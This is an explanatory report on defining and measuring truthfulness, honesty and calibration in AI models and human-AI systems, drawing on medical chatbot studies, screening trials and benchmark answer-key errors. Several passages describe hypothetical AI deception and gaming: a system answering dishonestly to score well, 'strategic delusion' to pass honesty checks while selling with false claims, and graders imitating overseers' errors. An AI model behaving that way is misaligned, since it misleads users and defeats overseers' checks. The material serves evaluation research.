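# Truthfulness in AI models and human-AI decision systems: what it means and how to measure it

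## What is judged when a model, or a model and a person, gives an answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. It is truthful if it states few or no falsehoods, and auditors test this by comparing its statements with evidence about the world. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, and these systems still output false statements at times. Often a model and one or more people both affect the result, an arrangement called a hybrid system. For example, a doctor reads a suggested dose and then prescribes, or a radiologist looks only at the scans that a program has flagged. A hybrid system can produce bad decisions from good answers, so an audit has to settle early what it is judging.

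### How a model produces an answer

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, they run a huge body of text through a network of simple calculating units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units (the weights) until the network predicts the text well. In post-training, they prepare the model for use, for example by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that software verifies as correct.

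A trained model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "The most paracetamol an adult may take in 24 hours is", the model might assign a probability of 90% to the token "4" and 6% to "3". Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, but they generate those steps in the same way.

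Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) put three hard dosing questions about patients with failing kidneys to six free chatbots between July and September 2025. Each of the six investigators also gave one chatbot the same questions three times, in fresh browser sessions. The recommended daily dose varied by an average of 50% with OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, and 469% with ChatGPT, relative to the lowest dose in each set. The test was small and newer versions may be more consistent, but a single reply is weak evidence about a model.

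Generating text token by token does not include checking it against the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. His birthday cannot be worked out from other people's, so a model can learn what a birthday looks like without learning his.

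"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues mathematically that pre-training would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. Any model that generates text can also be used to classify statements, by counting those it gives a high enough probability as valid and the rest as errors. If this classifier is often wrong, the model must also generate errors, at a rate at least roughly twice the classifier's. A simpler bound applies to facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong.

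The bound applies to models that have only been pre-trained, whose probabilities closely follow the frequencies in their training text. It does not apply to a program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Post-training could make a model behave more like that program, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing because they give "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer.

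Large models seldom err on facts that their training text repeats often, such as the paracetamol limit, which appears on packets and health websites. They are less reliable on rare facts, such as an obscure person's birthday. In *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, which used the Chinese pharmacist licensing examination, several models invented drug names, dosages or adverse reactions on obscure questions. A test made up of well-known facts will therefore make a model look more accurate than it is.

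Most people use a model as part of a larger system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. With search or retrieval, the system first fetches documents that seem relevant and adds their text to the model's input before the model generates an answer. The documents can supply facts newer than the training data, and readers can check the answer against them. *A collaborative large language model for drug analysis* describes DrugGPT, which draws on clinical knowledge bases partly so that clinicians can trace where a recommendation comes from. But the model still generates the answer, and the argument of Kalai and colleagues also covers search-and-retrieval models. The search can fetch the wrong document, the model can misstate the right one, and an accurate document may concern a different kind of patient.

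### One question, five things to examine

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult may take in a day. The chatbot answers "4,000 mg", states 95% confidence and links to a health authority. The person then takes eight 500 mg tablets over the day. An examiner can judge the answer, the stated confidence, the source, the model's internal state or the person's decision, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another.

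The answer "4,000 mg" matches official limits on how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. The US FDA's consumer guidance, *Acetaminophen* (the American name for the drug), sets a maximum of 4,000 mg in 24 hours from the age of 12. The British NHS's *Paracetamol for adults* allows the same amount, as eight 500 mg tablets, but warns that people under 50 kg may need less. The Irish health service's *Paracetamol dosing for adult patients under 50 kg* limits these adults to 15 mg per kilogram per dose, up to four times a day. It describes a 78-year-old nursing-home resident who weighed 34 kg, which made her limit 500 mg per dose, or 2,000 mg a day. Staff gave her four doses of 1,000 mg in 24 hours, and she spent a week in hospital with liver injury before recovering. No chatbot was involved, but "4,000 mg" would have been a correct answer to the general question and twice the safe amount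 for her. The examiner therefore has to specify the question before marking the answer.

Stated confidence can only be judged over many answers, because one correct reply cannot show whether 95% was the right figure. If the confidence is calibrated, about 95 in 100 replies given with 95% confidence will be right. Cautious wording is a poor substitute for calibrated confidence. In the kidney study, Claude, Copilot and Perplexity all scored 69.3% for agreement with the doses that the investigators had drawn from the literature, but Claude's responses acknowledged uncertainty in all 18 cases, Perplexity's in six and Copilot's in one.

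An answer that cites a source needs three separate checks: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim (grounding), and whether the claim is true. Hambrick and colleagues found invented sources in one of the six Claude responses that cited any, and in one of the three Gemini responses whose sources they could trace. Those counts are too small to rank the two models. Perplexity's sources were all real and suited to the patient's age and condition, but its doses scored only 69.3%. In the paracetamol question, the FDA text gives no separate limit for light adults, so a chatbot that found it and copied it accurately would have given the 34 kg woman a well-grounded but dangerous answer.

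Researchers use "internal state" to mean the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work which found that these numbers carry signals about whether an answer is accurate and how uncertain the model is. Reading them requires access to the model's inner workings, which outside auditors often lack. They matter most for judging honesty, which means stating only what the system believes, because a model could output one answer while its internal state indicated another. The chain of thought can't replace them, because it is also generated text and may not reflect the computation behind the answer.

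The decision a person makes with a model's help can also be judged. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asked which conditions might be involved and what to do. Some used one of three models from 2024, while a control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. When the models worked alone from the full scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than the control group.

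The models scored about 95% when tested alone, and the transcripts show where that knowledge was lost when people used them. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and many people then left it out of their final answer.

### Forms of hybrid system

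In that experiment the model advised and a person decided, an arrangement that can work much better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 students diagnosed written cases. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The participants were medical students rather than members of the general public, and the tasks also differed, so I would not expect either figure to carry over to a new setting.

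*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) distinguishes two ways a person and a model can produce an answer together. In the first, the final answer must be either the person's own or the model's, so an auditor can count how often the person relied on each. In the second, the two exchange information and may reach a third answer that neither began with, which an auditor can't count as the person following or rejecting the model.

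In a second form, the model sorts cases and people see only some of them. A Spanish breast cancer screening trial, with 31,301 women according to the Institut national du cancer, let software exclude low-risk mammograms from human reading. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read about a third of the examinations. The programme found 15% more cancers and recalled nearly 15% more women for further tests. The danger is that in routine use no person reads the excluded mammograms, so a missed cancer goes undetected until symptoms or a later screen reveal it. Having someone read a sample of the excluded mammograms could catch some of these cancers earlier.

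In the Swedish MASAI trial of over 100,000 women, a person read every scan. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the software sent low-risk cases to one radiologist and high-risk cases to two, and also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. The software therefore both sorted cases and gave advice, and real systems often combine roles in this way.

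A model can also draft an answer for a person to check, and whether the model's errors reach the final answer then depends on that check. In the kidney study, one Claude response gave several lines of correct equations, then recommended 320 to 400 mg of an antibiotic a day for a 10 kg child. It converted this to 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour, when the correct figure is 1.3 to 1.7. The daily dose was also less than half of what the literature supports. A hurried reader would see the equations and approve the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "automation bias" for the tendency to trust AI output without enough scrutiny.

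Finally, people and a model can judge separately, with a rule to combine their results. For numerical estimates, the rule may be to take the average, so a doctor's risk estimate of 30% and a model's estimate of 50% would give 40%. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the software's result. A high software score sent the scan to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

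Results depend on how the software is used and how disagreements are settled. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of more than a million examinations, found that screening with AI detected cancer at almost the same rate overall as screening by two human readers. When the software sorted examinations, recalls fell by 11% on average. When it served as an independent reader, the change in recalls ranged from a 20% decrease to a 90% increase, depending partly on how the screening programme settled disagreements. "Radiologists with AI" is therefore too vague to describe what an audit has tested.

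### The numbers an audit uses

Screening also illustrates the basic measures. The table follows 1,000 women. Its recalls approximate the MASAI results in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, which reports about six cancers found per 1,000 screens and false positives of 1.5%. The one missed cancer is an assumption.

| | Recalled | Not recalled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 6 | 1 | 7 |
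| No cancer | 15 | 978 | 993 |
| Total | 21 | 979 | 1,000 |

The error rate is the share of all judgements that are wrong, here 16 of 1,000, or 1.6%. A false alarm is a recall of a healthy woman, and the false-alarm rate is 15 of the 993 healthy women, or 1.5%. A miss is a failure to recall a woman with cancer, and the miss rate is one of the seven women with cancer, or 14%. The base rate is the share of people tested who have the condition, here seven of 1,000, or 0.7%.

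A programme that recalled nobody would miss every cancer, yet its error rate would be only 0.7%, less than half that of the programme in the table. An error rate reported without the misses and false alarms can therefore make a useless system look accurate. The chance that a recalled woman has cancer also depends on the base rate. In the table, only six of the 21 recalled women, or 29%, have cancer. At a clinic where 200 of 1,000 women have cancer, the same miss and false-alarm rates would raise that share to about 93%.

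Auditors can rarely check every output, so they check a random sample, in which each output has the same chance of being selected. For example, if they draw 400 of 50,000 stored chatbot answers at random and find 40 wrong, they estimate that 10% of all the answers are wrong. If they instead checked 400 answers that users had complained about, they would find a much higher error rate and learn little about the other answers.

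Another draw of 400 would give a slightly different count. The 95% interval expresses that uncertainty. For an observed share *p* in a sample of *n*, a common approximation is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.10 and *n* = 400, this gives 7.1% to 12.9%. If the auditors repeated the procedure many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate. With 100 answers, the interval would run from 4.1% to 15.9%, so halving the width takes four times as many answers. The formula fails when errors are very rare. A sample of 400 with no errors gives an interval of zero width, although a system with a true error rate of 0.75% would produce such a sample about one time in 20. The interval also doesn't account for mistakes in the marking. If the reference answer ignores body weight, a larger sample narrows the interval but doesn't correct the error.

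Auditors first choose which property to measure and build an answer key, the set of reference answers that count as true. They can then score short answers, measure calibration, check long texts claim by claim and test for honesty. For systems that combine a person and a model, they also compare decisions made with and without the model and measure when people follow its advice. Finally, they monitor the system in use and turn a measure into a requirement.

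## Choosing what "truthful" is to mean

If a chatbot states that the Earth is flat, an auditor can compare the statement with the Earth's actual shape or with whatever the chatbot's internal state indicates about that shape. The two comparisons can give opposite results, so the auditor has to choose between them before writing any test questions.

### Truthful, honest and undeluded

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) distinguishes three properties by comparing a system's statements, its beliefs and the world, two at a time.

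| Property | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Whatever the system states is true | ∀S (states(S) → true(S)) |
| Honest | Whatever the system states, it believes | ∀S (states(S) → believes(S)) |
| Undeluded | Whatever the system believes is true | ∀S (believes(S) → true(S)) |

The symbol ∀S means "for every statement S", and the arrow means "implies". "Belief" is a loose term here. A system's beliefs should predict what it does in situations where it acts competently, and they should correspond to the computations that cause its behaviour.

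A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. Honesty alone does not guarantee truth. In *Truthful and honest AI*, a call for research proposals, Evans describes a system that believes the Earth is flat and says so, which makes it honest but not truthful. Another system with the same belief answers "round" to do better on science quizzes, so its answer is true but dishonest.

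*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives stricter definitions for questions with a fixed set of possible answers. The truthful answer is the correct one, and the honest answer is the one the system believes is most probable. If a weather system gives "sunny" a probability of 60%, then "sunny" is its honest answer, whether or not the day turns out sunny. Friedl and colleagues point out that any system can be honest in this sense but may lack the knowledge it needs to be truthful.

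Other writers use the same words differently. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces a text describing the character that Claude's developer wants the model to have. The text's entry for "Truthful" begins with Claude sincerely asserting only what it believes to be true, which Evans and colleagues would call honesty. A published truthfulness score therefore means little until the reader knows which two things the testers compared.

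All three formulas begin with "if", so a system that states nothing and believes nothing satisfies them all. Evans and colleagues compare this to logic, where a good proof system should prove only truths (soundness) and be able to prove every truth (completeness). Likewise, an auditor needs to measure how much a system answers as well as how truthful it is. Suppose one chatbot answers 20 of 100 questions and gets 19 right, while another answers 90 and gets 81 right. The first is more truthful, at 95% against 90%, but it answered only 19 of the 100 questions correctly.

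### From falsehood to negligent falsehood

A rule against all falsehoods would be unworkable, because often nobody, including the examiners, knows which statements are false. Evans and colleagues therefore target suspected falsehoods, which are statements unacceptably likely to be false. Since the system may have had no way of recognising a suspected falsehood, their rule penalises only negligent falsehoods, which are those that an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognised.

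To decide whether a statement is unacceptably likely to be false, examiners use everything they know, including facts that emerged after the system made the statement. They also consider its wording, so a claim with a 60% chance of being true may be acceptable with "probably" in front of it but not as a flat assertion.

To decide whether a system could have known, examiners use only information available at the time, including what the developer or owner should reasonably have supplied. They also consider what AI systems of the day could recognise, regardless of the abilities of the system being examined. Otherwise a company could escape blame by deploying a weak model. Examiners do not consider why the system made the statement.

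One way to judge whether a claim is negligent is to compare it with other systems' answers in the same situation. Evans and colleagues imagine a sales system that claims its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only UVB. If nearly all other sales systems, asked about the same hats, give a more accurate answer or say "I don't know", the claim was negligent. The comparison is unreliable if every sales system has the same incentive to exaggerate.

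Alternatively, the examiners and a benchmark group of AI systems can each score the statement for accuracy from 0 to 1. If both scores fall below a set threshold, the statement is a negligent falsehood. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and a chatbot says that a brand of tablets is safe, a week before the maker recalls them. Examiners who know about the recall give the statement 0.05, but the benchmark systems, limited to what was known that week, give it 0.95, so it is false but not negligent. If the chatbot repeats the statement a month after the recall notice, the benchmark score might drop to 0.1. Both scores would then be below the threshold, making the statement a negligent falsehood.

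As benchmark systems improve, they detect more falsehoods, so the standard rises. Evans and colleagues want this, but it makes results from different years harder to compare. A model could give identical answers two years in a row and be counted as having more negligent falsehoods in the second. An auditor who wants to track a trend should therefore keep using the old benchmark alongside the new one.

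Everything so far concerns narrow truthfulness, which means only avoiding falsehoods. Broad truthfulness also requires a system to avoid misleading people with true statements, to be clear and informative, and to be calibrated and open about the limits of its knowledge. For example, a chatbot that accurately quotes the FDA's maximum paracetamol dose to a woman who weighs 34 kg is narrowly but not broadly truthful, because it misleads her about how much she can safely take.

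Evans and colleagues want systems to be broadly truthful, but they would base standards on narrow truthfulness because developers and examiners would be unable to agree on what broad truthfulness requires. They hope follow-up questions can make up some of the difference. A user could ask whether an informed third party would find the answer misleading, and a false "no" would itself violate the narrow standard. But this works only if the user suspects a problem, and the woman in the example has no reason to.

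### Judging truth or judging belief

Evans and colleagues argue against relying on honesty alone, even though people usually blame a liar more than someone who is mistaken. This is partly because it is hard to establish what a system believes. If a model can predict that a scientist would answer "yes" to a question and a layperson "no", it is unclear which answer the model itself believes. It is no easier to establish what a system intends. *Would AI Lie to You?*, by the computer scientist James Hendler in Communications of the ACM, argues that a generative model cannot lie because lying requires an intention to make someone believe an untruth. Evans and colleagues avoid the problem by defining an AI lie as a falsehood strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth.

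Researchers have made some progress in reading AI models' beliefs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that techniques for interpreting a network's internal numbers can sometimes suggest what the model assesses as true. But a rule that depends on those techniques gives developers a reason to build systems that resist them.

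Even a perfect belief detector would let some false claims through. Suppose a developer trains the hat-selling system with one reward for each sale and another for passing an honesty check. The false claim about ultraviolet light sells hats, but it fails the check as long as the system's internal state marks it as false. Training could remove the claim, or it could change the internal state so that the claim counts as a belief and earns both rewards. Evans and colleagues call the second outcome strategic delusion. They inferred it from incentives, not experiments, so it is a risk to design against rather than a documented behavior of current models. Checking the claim against the hats themselves would show that it is false, whether or not it counts as a belief.

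Truth scores don't show why a system went wrong. The 2026 Singapore document distinguishes dishonesty, in which a system asserts something contrary to its beliefs, from incompetence, in which it fails to form accurate beliefs. A developer would need to fix these in different ways. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) makes dishonesty easier to test by counting as dishonest only explicit claims that conflict with the model's judgement when it makes them. This definition excludes implied claims, omissions and misstated confidence.

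A third idea, epistemic honesty, avoids some of these difficulties. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, define it as making claims in proportion to their justification, which includes qualifying what is uncertain and withholding what one does not know. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, similarly asks models to assert claims as firmly as their evidence warrants. Neither standard requires an examiner to determine what the model believes. Strategic delusion wouldn't make the hat seller honest in this sense, because believing a claim adds no evidence for it.

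DeVilling also shows how a calibrated model can mislead. In one example, a model answers 50 trivia questions with an internal confidence of 70% and gets 35 right, so its confidence is calibrated. But it phrases every reply as "The answer is X", so users who trust the wording get 15 wrong answers without warning. In another example, a model gives a 40% probability to the view that invading "Sea Peoples" caused the Bronze Age collapse, more than to any other explanation, and states it as fact. That answer is honest by the definition of Friedl and colleagues because it is the model's best guess, but DeVilling would call it misleading.

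The rule against negligent falsehoods already covers most of what DeVilling's standard covers, because it considers expressed confidence. The two standards differ on lucky guesses. If a chatbot without tracking data says that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday, and it does, examiners who check afterwards will find the statement true, but DeVilling would still penalise it. The standards disagree less over many answers, because a system that guesses will also often be wrong. If it gets one parcel in five right, 80 of every 100 guesses will be false.

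Epistemic honesty is also difficult to measure in full. DeVilling proposes dividing expressed confidence by evidential support, with a result near 1 as the ideal, but concedes that no one has yet solved how to measure the support. Şenol and colleagues test a narrower part of epistemic honesty with 3,000 questions that a model should be unable, or at least unlikely, to answer from the information it has, such as questions about invented entities or events after its training data ends. Across the 14 models in their main analysis, the combined score ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 (higher is better), even though nearly all the models could find answers that a document plainly contained. Because the test still needs an answer key, it supplements a check of truth but cannot replace one.

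### Who decides what is true

Evans and colleagues use a deliberately minimal account of truth, on which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. This definition doesn't mention what anyone accepts. It is their reply to a sceptic who may object that examiners compare statements only with what their society accepts, never with the world. Sixteenth-century physicians, for example, might have approved "bleeding cures fevers" and failed a system that denied it. But their verdict is troubling only because bleeding does not in fact cure fevers, so the sceptic's example also relies on the minimal account.

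The objection is much stronger against answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) separates truth from accuracy, which often means agreement with a predetermined "ground truth" dataset. A score of 95% means only that the system agreed with the key 95% of the time. Evans accepts that a system which repeats a mistaken expert consensus might still count as truthful. It would not be truthful by the formula in the table, but it might be free of negligence, because no system of its day could have identified the mistake.

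Evans and colleagues want examiners to rely on evidence rather than earlier verdicts, and to treat many of their judgements as provisional. They would also let a system dispute a verdict as long as it says it is doing so. The danger that a government or company could control the examiners is a matter for the design of requirements.

Some questions, such as whether minimum wages reduce employment, have no agreed answer even among people who have studied them carefully. Evans and colleagues suggest penalising only overconfidence on such questions. A system would fail if it flatly stated that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but would pass if it said that minimum wages do not seem to reduce employment much in most places and that many people read the evidence differently.

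A claim can be overconfident even if it includes a probability. If a system said, after considering all the relevant evidence, that God is exactly 72% likely to exist, it would be claiming that further evidence should hardly change that figure. Examiners could mark this as overconfident without having their own estimate.

The proposal has drawbacks. It lets a system suggest that the Earth is flat if it adds that almost every scientist disagrees. A persuasive system might still mislead people despite such a caveat, so Evans and colleagues consider requiring systems to state the consensus whenever they depart from it. Developers might also attach caveats to everything, although users would probably find this irritating and choose other products. Someone must still decide which questions are contested, and a company could gain by having an inconvenient finding classified as contested. Auditors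 can limit the damage by testing systems on the settled facts around a dispute. For example, they can check what a system says about how economists answered a particular survey on minimum wages, even if they can't check what it says about the effect of minimum wages.

### When the system knows more than its examiners

In 2021, Evans and colleagues wrote that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost all questions. Examiners can no longer assume this. When they can't verify a claim, they can reject it and lose whatever the system has discovered, or accept it and leave the system free to state falsehoods.

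Friedl and colleagues analyse training under these conditions. In one of their examples, a human engineer labels code as correct or faulty, and the developers reward the system for matching the labels. The system could learn to report whether the code is correct, or what the engineer would say about it. If the engineer made no mistakes during training, both policies earn full reward, and the system's behaviour doesn't show which one it learned.

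On harder code, agreeing with the engineer is no longer the same as being right. Suppose the system judges 100 faulty programs, and the engineer would miss the fault in 30 of them. A system that imitates the engineer calls those 30 correct, and the engineer, acting as examiner, marks all 100 judgements as right when only 70 are.

Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on behaviour can rule out this outcome if the method treats equally capable systems alike. The result is worse if the engineer's labels contain mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, because a fully capable system will then reproduce the engineer's verdicts, including the mistakes. The proofs rest on idealised assumptions, such as that systems act optimally and share a vocabulary with the developers. They show that honest behaviour in training doesn't guarantee honest behaviour outside it, but not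 how often real systems go wrong.

Honesty is a more attractive target here. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable system with enough information is truthful if and only if it is honest, so an examiner who could verify honesty directly would not need to know the answers. Evans and colleagues similarly suggest that developers inspect the internal mechanisms behind a claim when nobody can check the claim itself. They also propose that examiners work with trusted AI systems, but part of the problem then becomes establishing that those systems deserve the trust.

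### Statements made by a model and people together

Evans and colleagues describe a company spokesperson who sincerely says something that other staff know to be false. We might say that the company lied, although the spokesperson did not. They use the example to warn that a network of AI systems could output falsehoods even if no single part states anything it disbelieves. Such a network does not violate an honesty rule, but its maker can still be held responsible under a truthfulness rule.

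The argument also holds when some of the parts are people. Suppose a model drafts a letter telling a patient to take up to 4,000 mg of paracetamol a day, and a nurse reads it, believes it and sends it. The patient weighs 34 kg, but her weight is in a record that neither the model nor the nurse opened. Both were honest by any belief-based definition, but the letter is still false for this patient.

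An auditor can extend the definitions to a hybrid system by treating the letter as the system's statement. The auditor still judges truthfulness by comparing the letter with the patient's actual limit. To judge negligence, the auditor asks whether the clinic's model, staff and records together could feasibly have revealed the error, and here they could. Honesty and delusion apply separately to the nurse and the model, because the pair has no single belief. If the nurse had known the right limit and sent the letter anyway, the nurse would have been dishonest but the model would not.

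Some hybrid systems produce a decision instead of a statement. Sending a patient home, for example, is neither true nor false, so the auditor has to judge whether it was the right decision.

### One statement under every definition

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she weighs 34 kg, and it replies, "You can safely take 4,000 mg of paracetamol a day." Her limit is 2,000 mg. Suppose also that the chatbot's internal state assigns a 60% probability to her limit being 4,000 mg and 40% to it being lower, and that most current systems would name a lower limit if given her weight.

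| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | No | The statement is false for someone of her weight |
| Undeluded | No | The answer that the system holds most probable is false |
| Honest | Yes | The system stated the answer that it holds most probable |
| Epistemically honest | No | Its evidence did not support so firm a claim |
| Suspected falsehood | Yes | Examiners with dosing guidance for light adults would judge it very likely false |
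| Negligent falsehood | Yes | Most systems of its day would have recognised the error |
| Broadly truthful | No | It is false, and the wording gives no sign of uncertainty |

Truthfulness is the best choice for comparing models on questions with settled answers, as long as the auditor also reports how many questions each model answered. Negligent falsehood suits rules and penalties, because it excuses errors that no system could have avoided. Honesty and delusion help developers find the cause of an error. In this case the chatbot's belief was wrong, so training it to report its beliefs more faithfully would not have protected the woman. Honesty also matters where nobody can check the answers. Epistemic honesty suits products whose users decide from the wording whether to seek a second opinion. Broad truthfulness works better as a design goal than as a pass mark.

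## Building an answer key and checking the graders

In a test with thousands of questions, people or models write the answer key in advance, and a grader, also a person or a model, marks answers against it. Mistakes in the key and mistakes by the grader both affect the score. Someone who sees only the score can't distinguish these mistakes from false answers by the model being tested.

### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

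In 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) lists the requirements for each question: it had to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, and its writer had to link to a web page supporting that answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" was not allowed because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both correct. The writer had to ask for the city or the company instead.

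The writer also looked at answers from four OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. A second person then answered the question without seeing the writer's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if their answers matched and the supporting pages came from at least two websites.

To estimate how many errors remained, OpenAI had a third person answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. A model grader marked 56 of these answers as wrong, and the researchers read all 56. The grader was mistaken in 15 cases, and the third person had given an incomplete answer or misread a source in 13. The other 28 were caused by faults in the test, such as a question that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) estimates an error rate of about 3%. The 95% interval for 28 faults in 1,000 questions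 is 1.8% to 3.8%.

The check can't detect a mistake that all three people share. If they all relied on the same wrong web page, their answers would match and the question would count as sound. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, so this may have happened. Requiring checkers to use different sources from the writer's would catch more of these errors.

### Other ways to write a key

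Some test makers deliberately restrict their sources. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test in which Wikipedia must support every answer, because its makers want to measure whether models retain facts that were probably in their training data. This suits a test of recall, but it carries Wikipedia's errors into the answer key.

In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked models for his own biography and marked the replies himself, so he did not rely on published sources. He could recognise a wrong birth year or an invented award at once. However, the test covers only one person's life, and nobody else can fully check his marking.

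Test makers also use models to help write answer keys. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) found three recurring faults in the reference answers of MedCalc, a test of medical calculations. GPT-4 seemed to have mistaken one patient's haemoglobin value for albumin, a different blood protein. The code for a coma score counted one value twice. Some questions had no valid answer, such as one that applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low. The researchers suggest keeping these questions but making "N/A" the reference answer, to test whether a model notices the problem.

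Even a check that finds no errors leaves some doubt. In *VeRA* (2026), experts checked 209 newly generated mathematics problems and found every answer correct, which rules out only error rates above 1.4%, with 95% confidence. Many of the problems were variants that shared a program for computing the answer, so a bug in one program could make the answers to all its variants wrong. Counting each of the 149 families of problems once raises the upper limit on the error rate to 2.0%.

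### What SimpleQA Verified changed

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) later cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. They criticised the original for wrong reference answers and repetition. For example, 119 questions asked for the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, so a model that knew them could gain almost three percentage points.

| Reason for removal | Questions removed |
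|---|---|
| Shared a source page with another question | 1,231 |
| Closely resembled another question | 431 |
| Relied on a website that restricts use by AI developers | 809 |
| Belonged to an over-represented topic or type of answer | 637 |
| Was ambiguous or had conflicting sources | 145 |
| Was too easy for leading models | 73 |

Of the 3,326 questions that Haas and colleagues removed, only 145 were cut for ambiguity or conflicting sources. But those 145 were 12% of the 1,218 questions left at that stage, four times OpenAI's estimate for the whole test. The two percentages measure different things. The researchers used models with web search to look for conflicts, and they removed numerical questions if any source differed from the reference answer by more than 5%. They had also favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, which tends to raise the share of questions with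 errors in the key.

The marking of numbers also changed. The original grader had to reject any number that didn't match the key to the last significant figure. The key listed 2,111,578 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, so a model that answered 2,111,532 failed. The new key gives an accepted range, usually about 1% either way for medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones, but small counts must still match exactly. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.9 points.

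Since the key is public, it can also enter a model's training data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test, lists Qwen3-Max-Instruct as a suspected case on its *SimpleQA Verified* page. A model that has memorised the key will reproduce its errors and receive credit for them.

### Why hard tests collect wrong reference answers

SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified both favoured questions that models got wrong. A model can fail a question because it is hard or because the reference answer is wrong, so this selection method keeps both kinds of question.

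Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined wrong labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs, each labelled with the object it shows. Two projects had people recheck the labels of 50,000 of these images. By one of these checks, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, but among the images that all 66 of Guo's image-recognition models got wrong, 61% of the labels were wrong. Only 11% of those images had a correct label and a single object, as a test maker would want.

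The same arithmetic applies to text. If 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong reference answers, a model that knows 60% of the answers will fail 388 of the 970 sound questions and also be marked wrong on nearly all of the 30 faulty ones. A test made from the questions it failed would have about 418 questions, 7% of them faulty. If the test included only questions that three models all failed, and only 97 of those were sound, 30 of the 127 questions, or 24%, would be faulty.

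Guo studied images, so the 61% figure does not apply to SimpleQA. Human checks can also remove many of the errors. OpenAI had a second person answer each question after the models had failed it, while Haas and colleagues looked for conflicting sources before their final selection. An auditor who builds a hard test should check the answer key after selecting the questions, as OpenAI did.

Using a model's failures to correct an answer key biases the key towards systems that answer as that model does. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrects a test about long documents by examining questions that one system answered confidently but got no marks for. This finds errors quickly, but it misses wrong reference answers that match the system's own. The paper acknowledges that the error rate of the whole key remains unknown. Checking a random sample of all the questions would provide an estimate.

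### Why a key with 3% errors cannot rank two models near 97%

A 3% error rate in the reference answers matters little when one model scores 80% and another 60%, but it matters a great deal when scores are near the top of the scale. Haas and colleagues report that models score in that range on SimpleQA Verified once they can use tools such as search. The table shows two models on 1,000 questions, 30 of which have wrong reference answers.

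| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 970 sound questions | 970 | 960 |
| Matches the wrong reference answer on the other 30 | 0 | 20 |
| **Score** | **97.0%** | **98.0%** |
| Gives the true answer on those 30 | 30 | 10 |
| **Share of answers that are true** | **100%** | **97.0%** |

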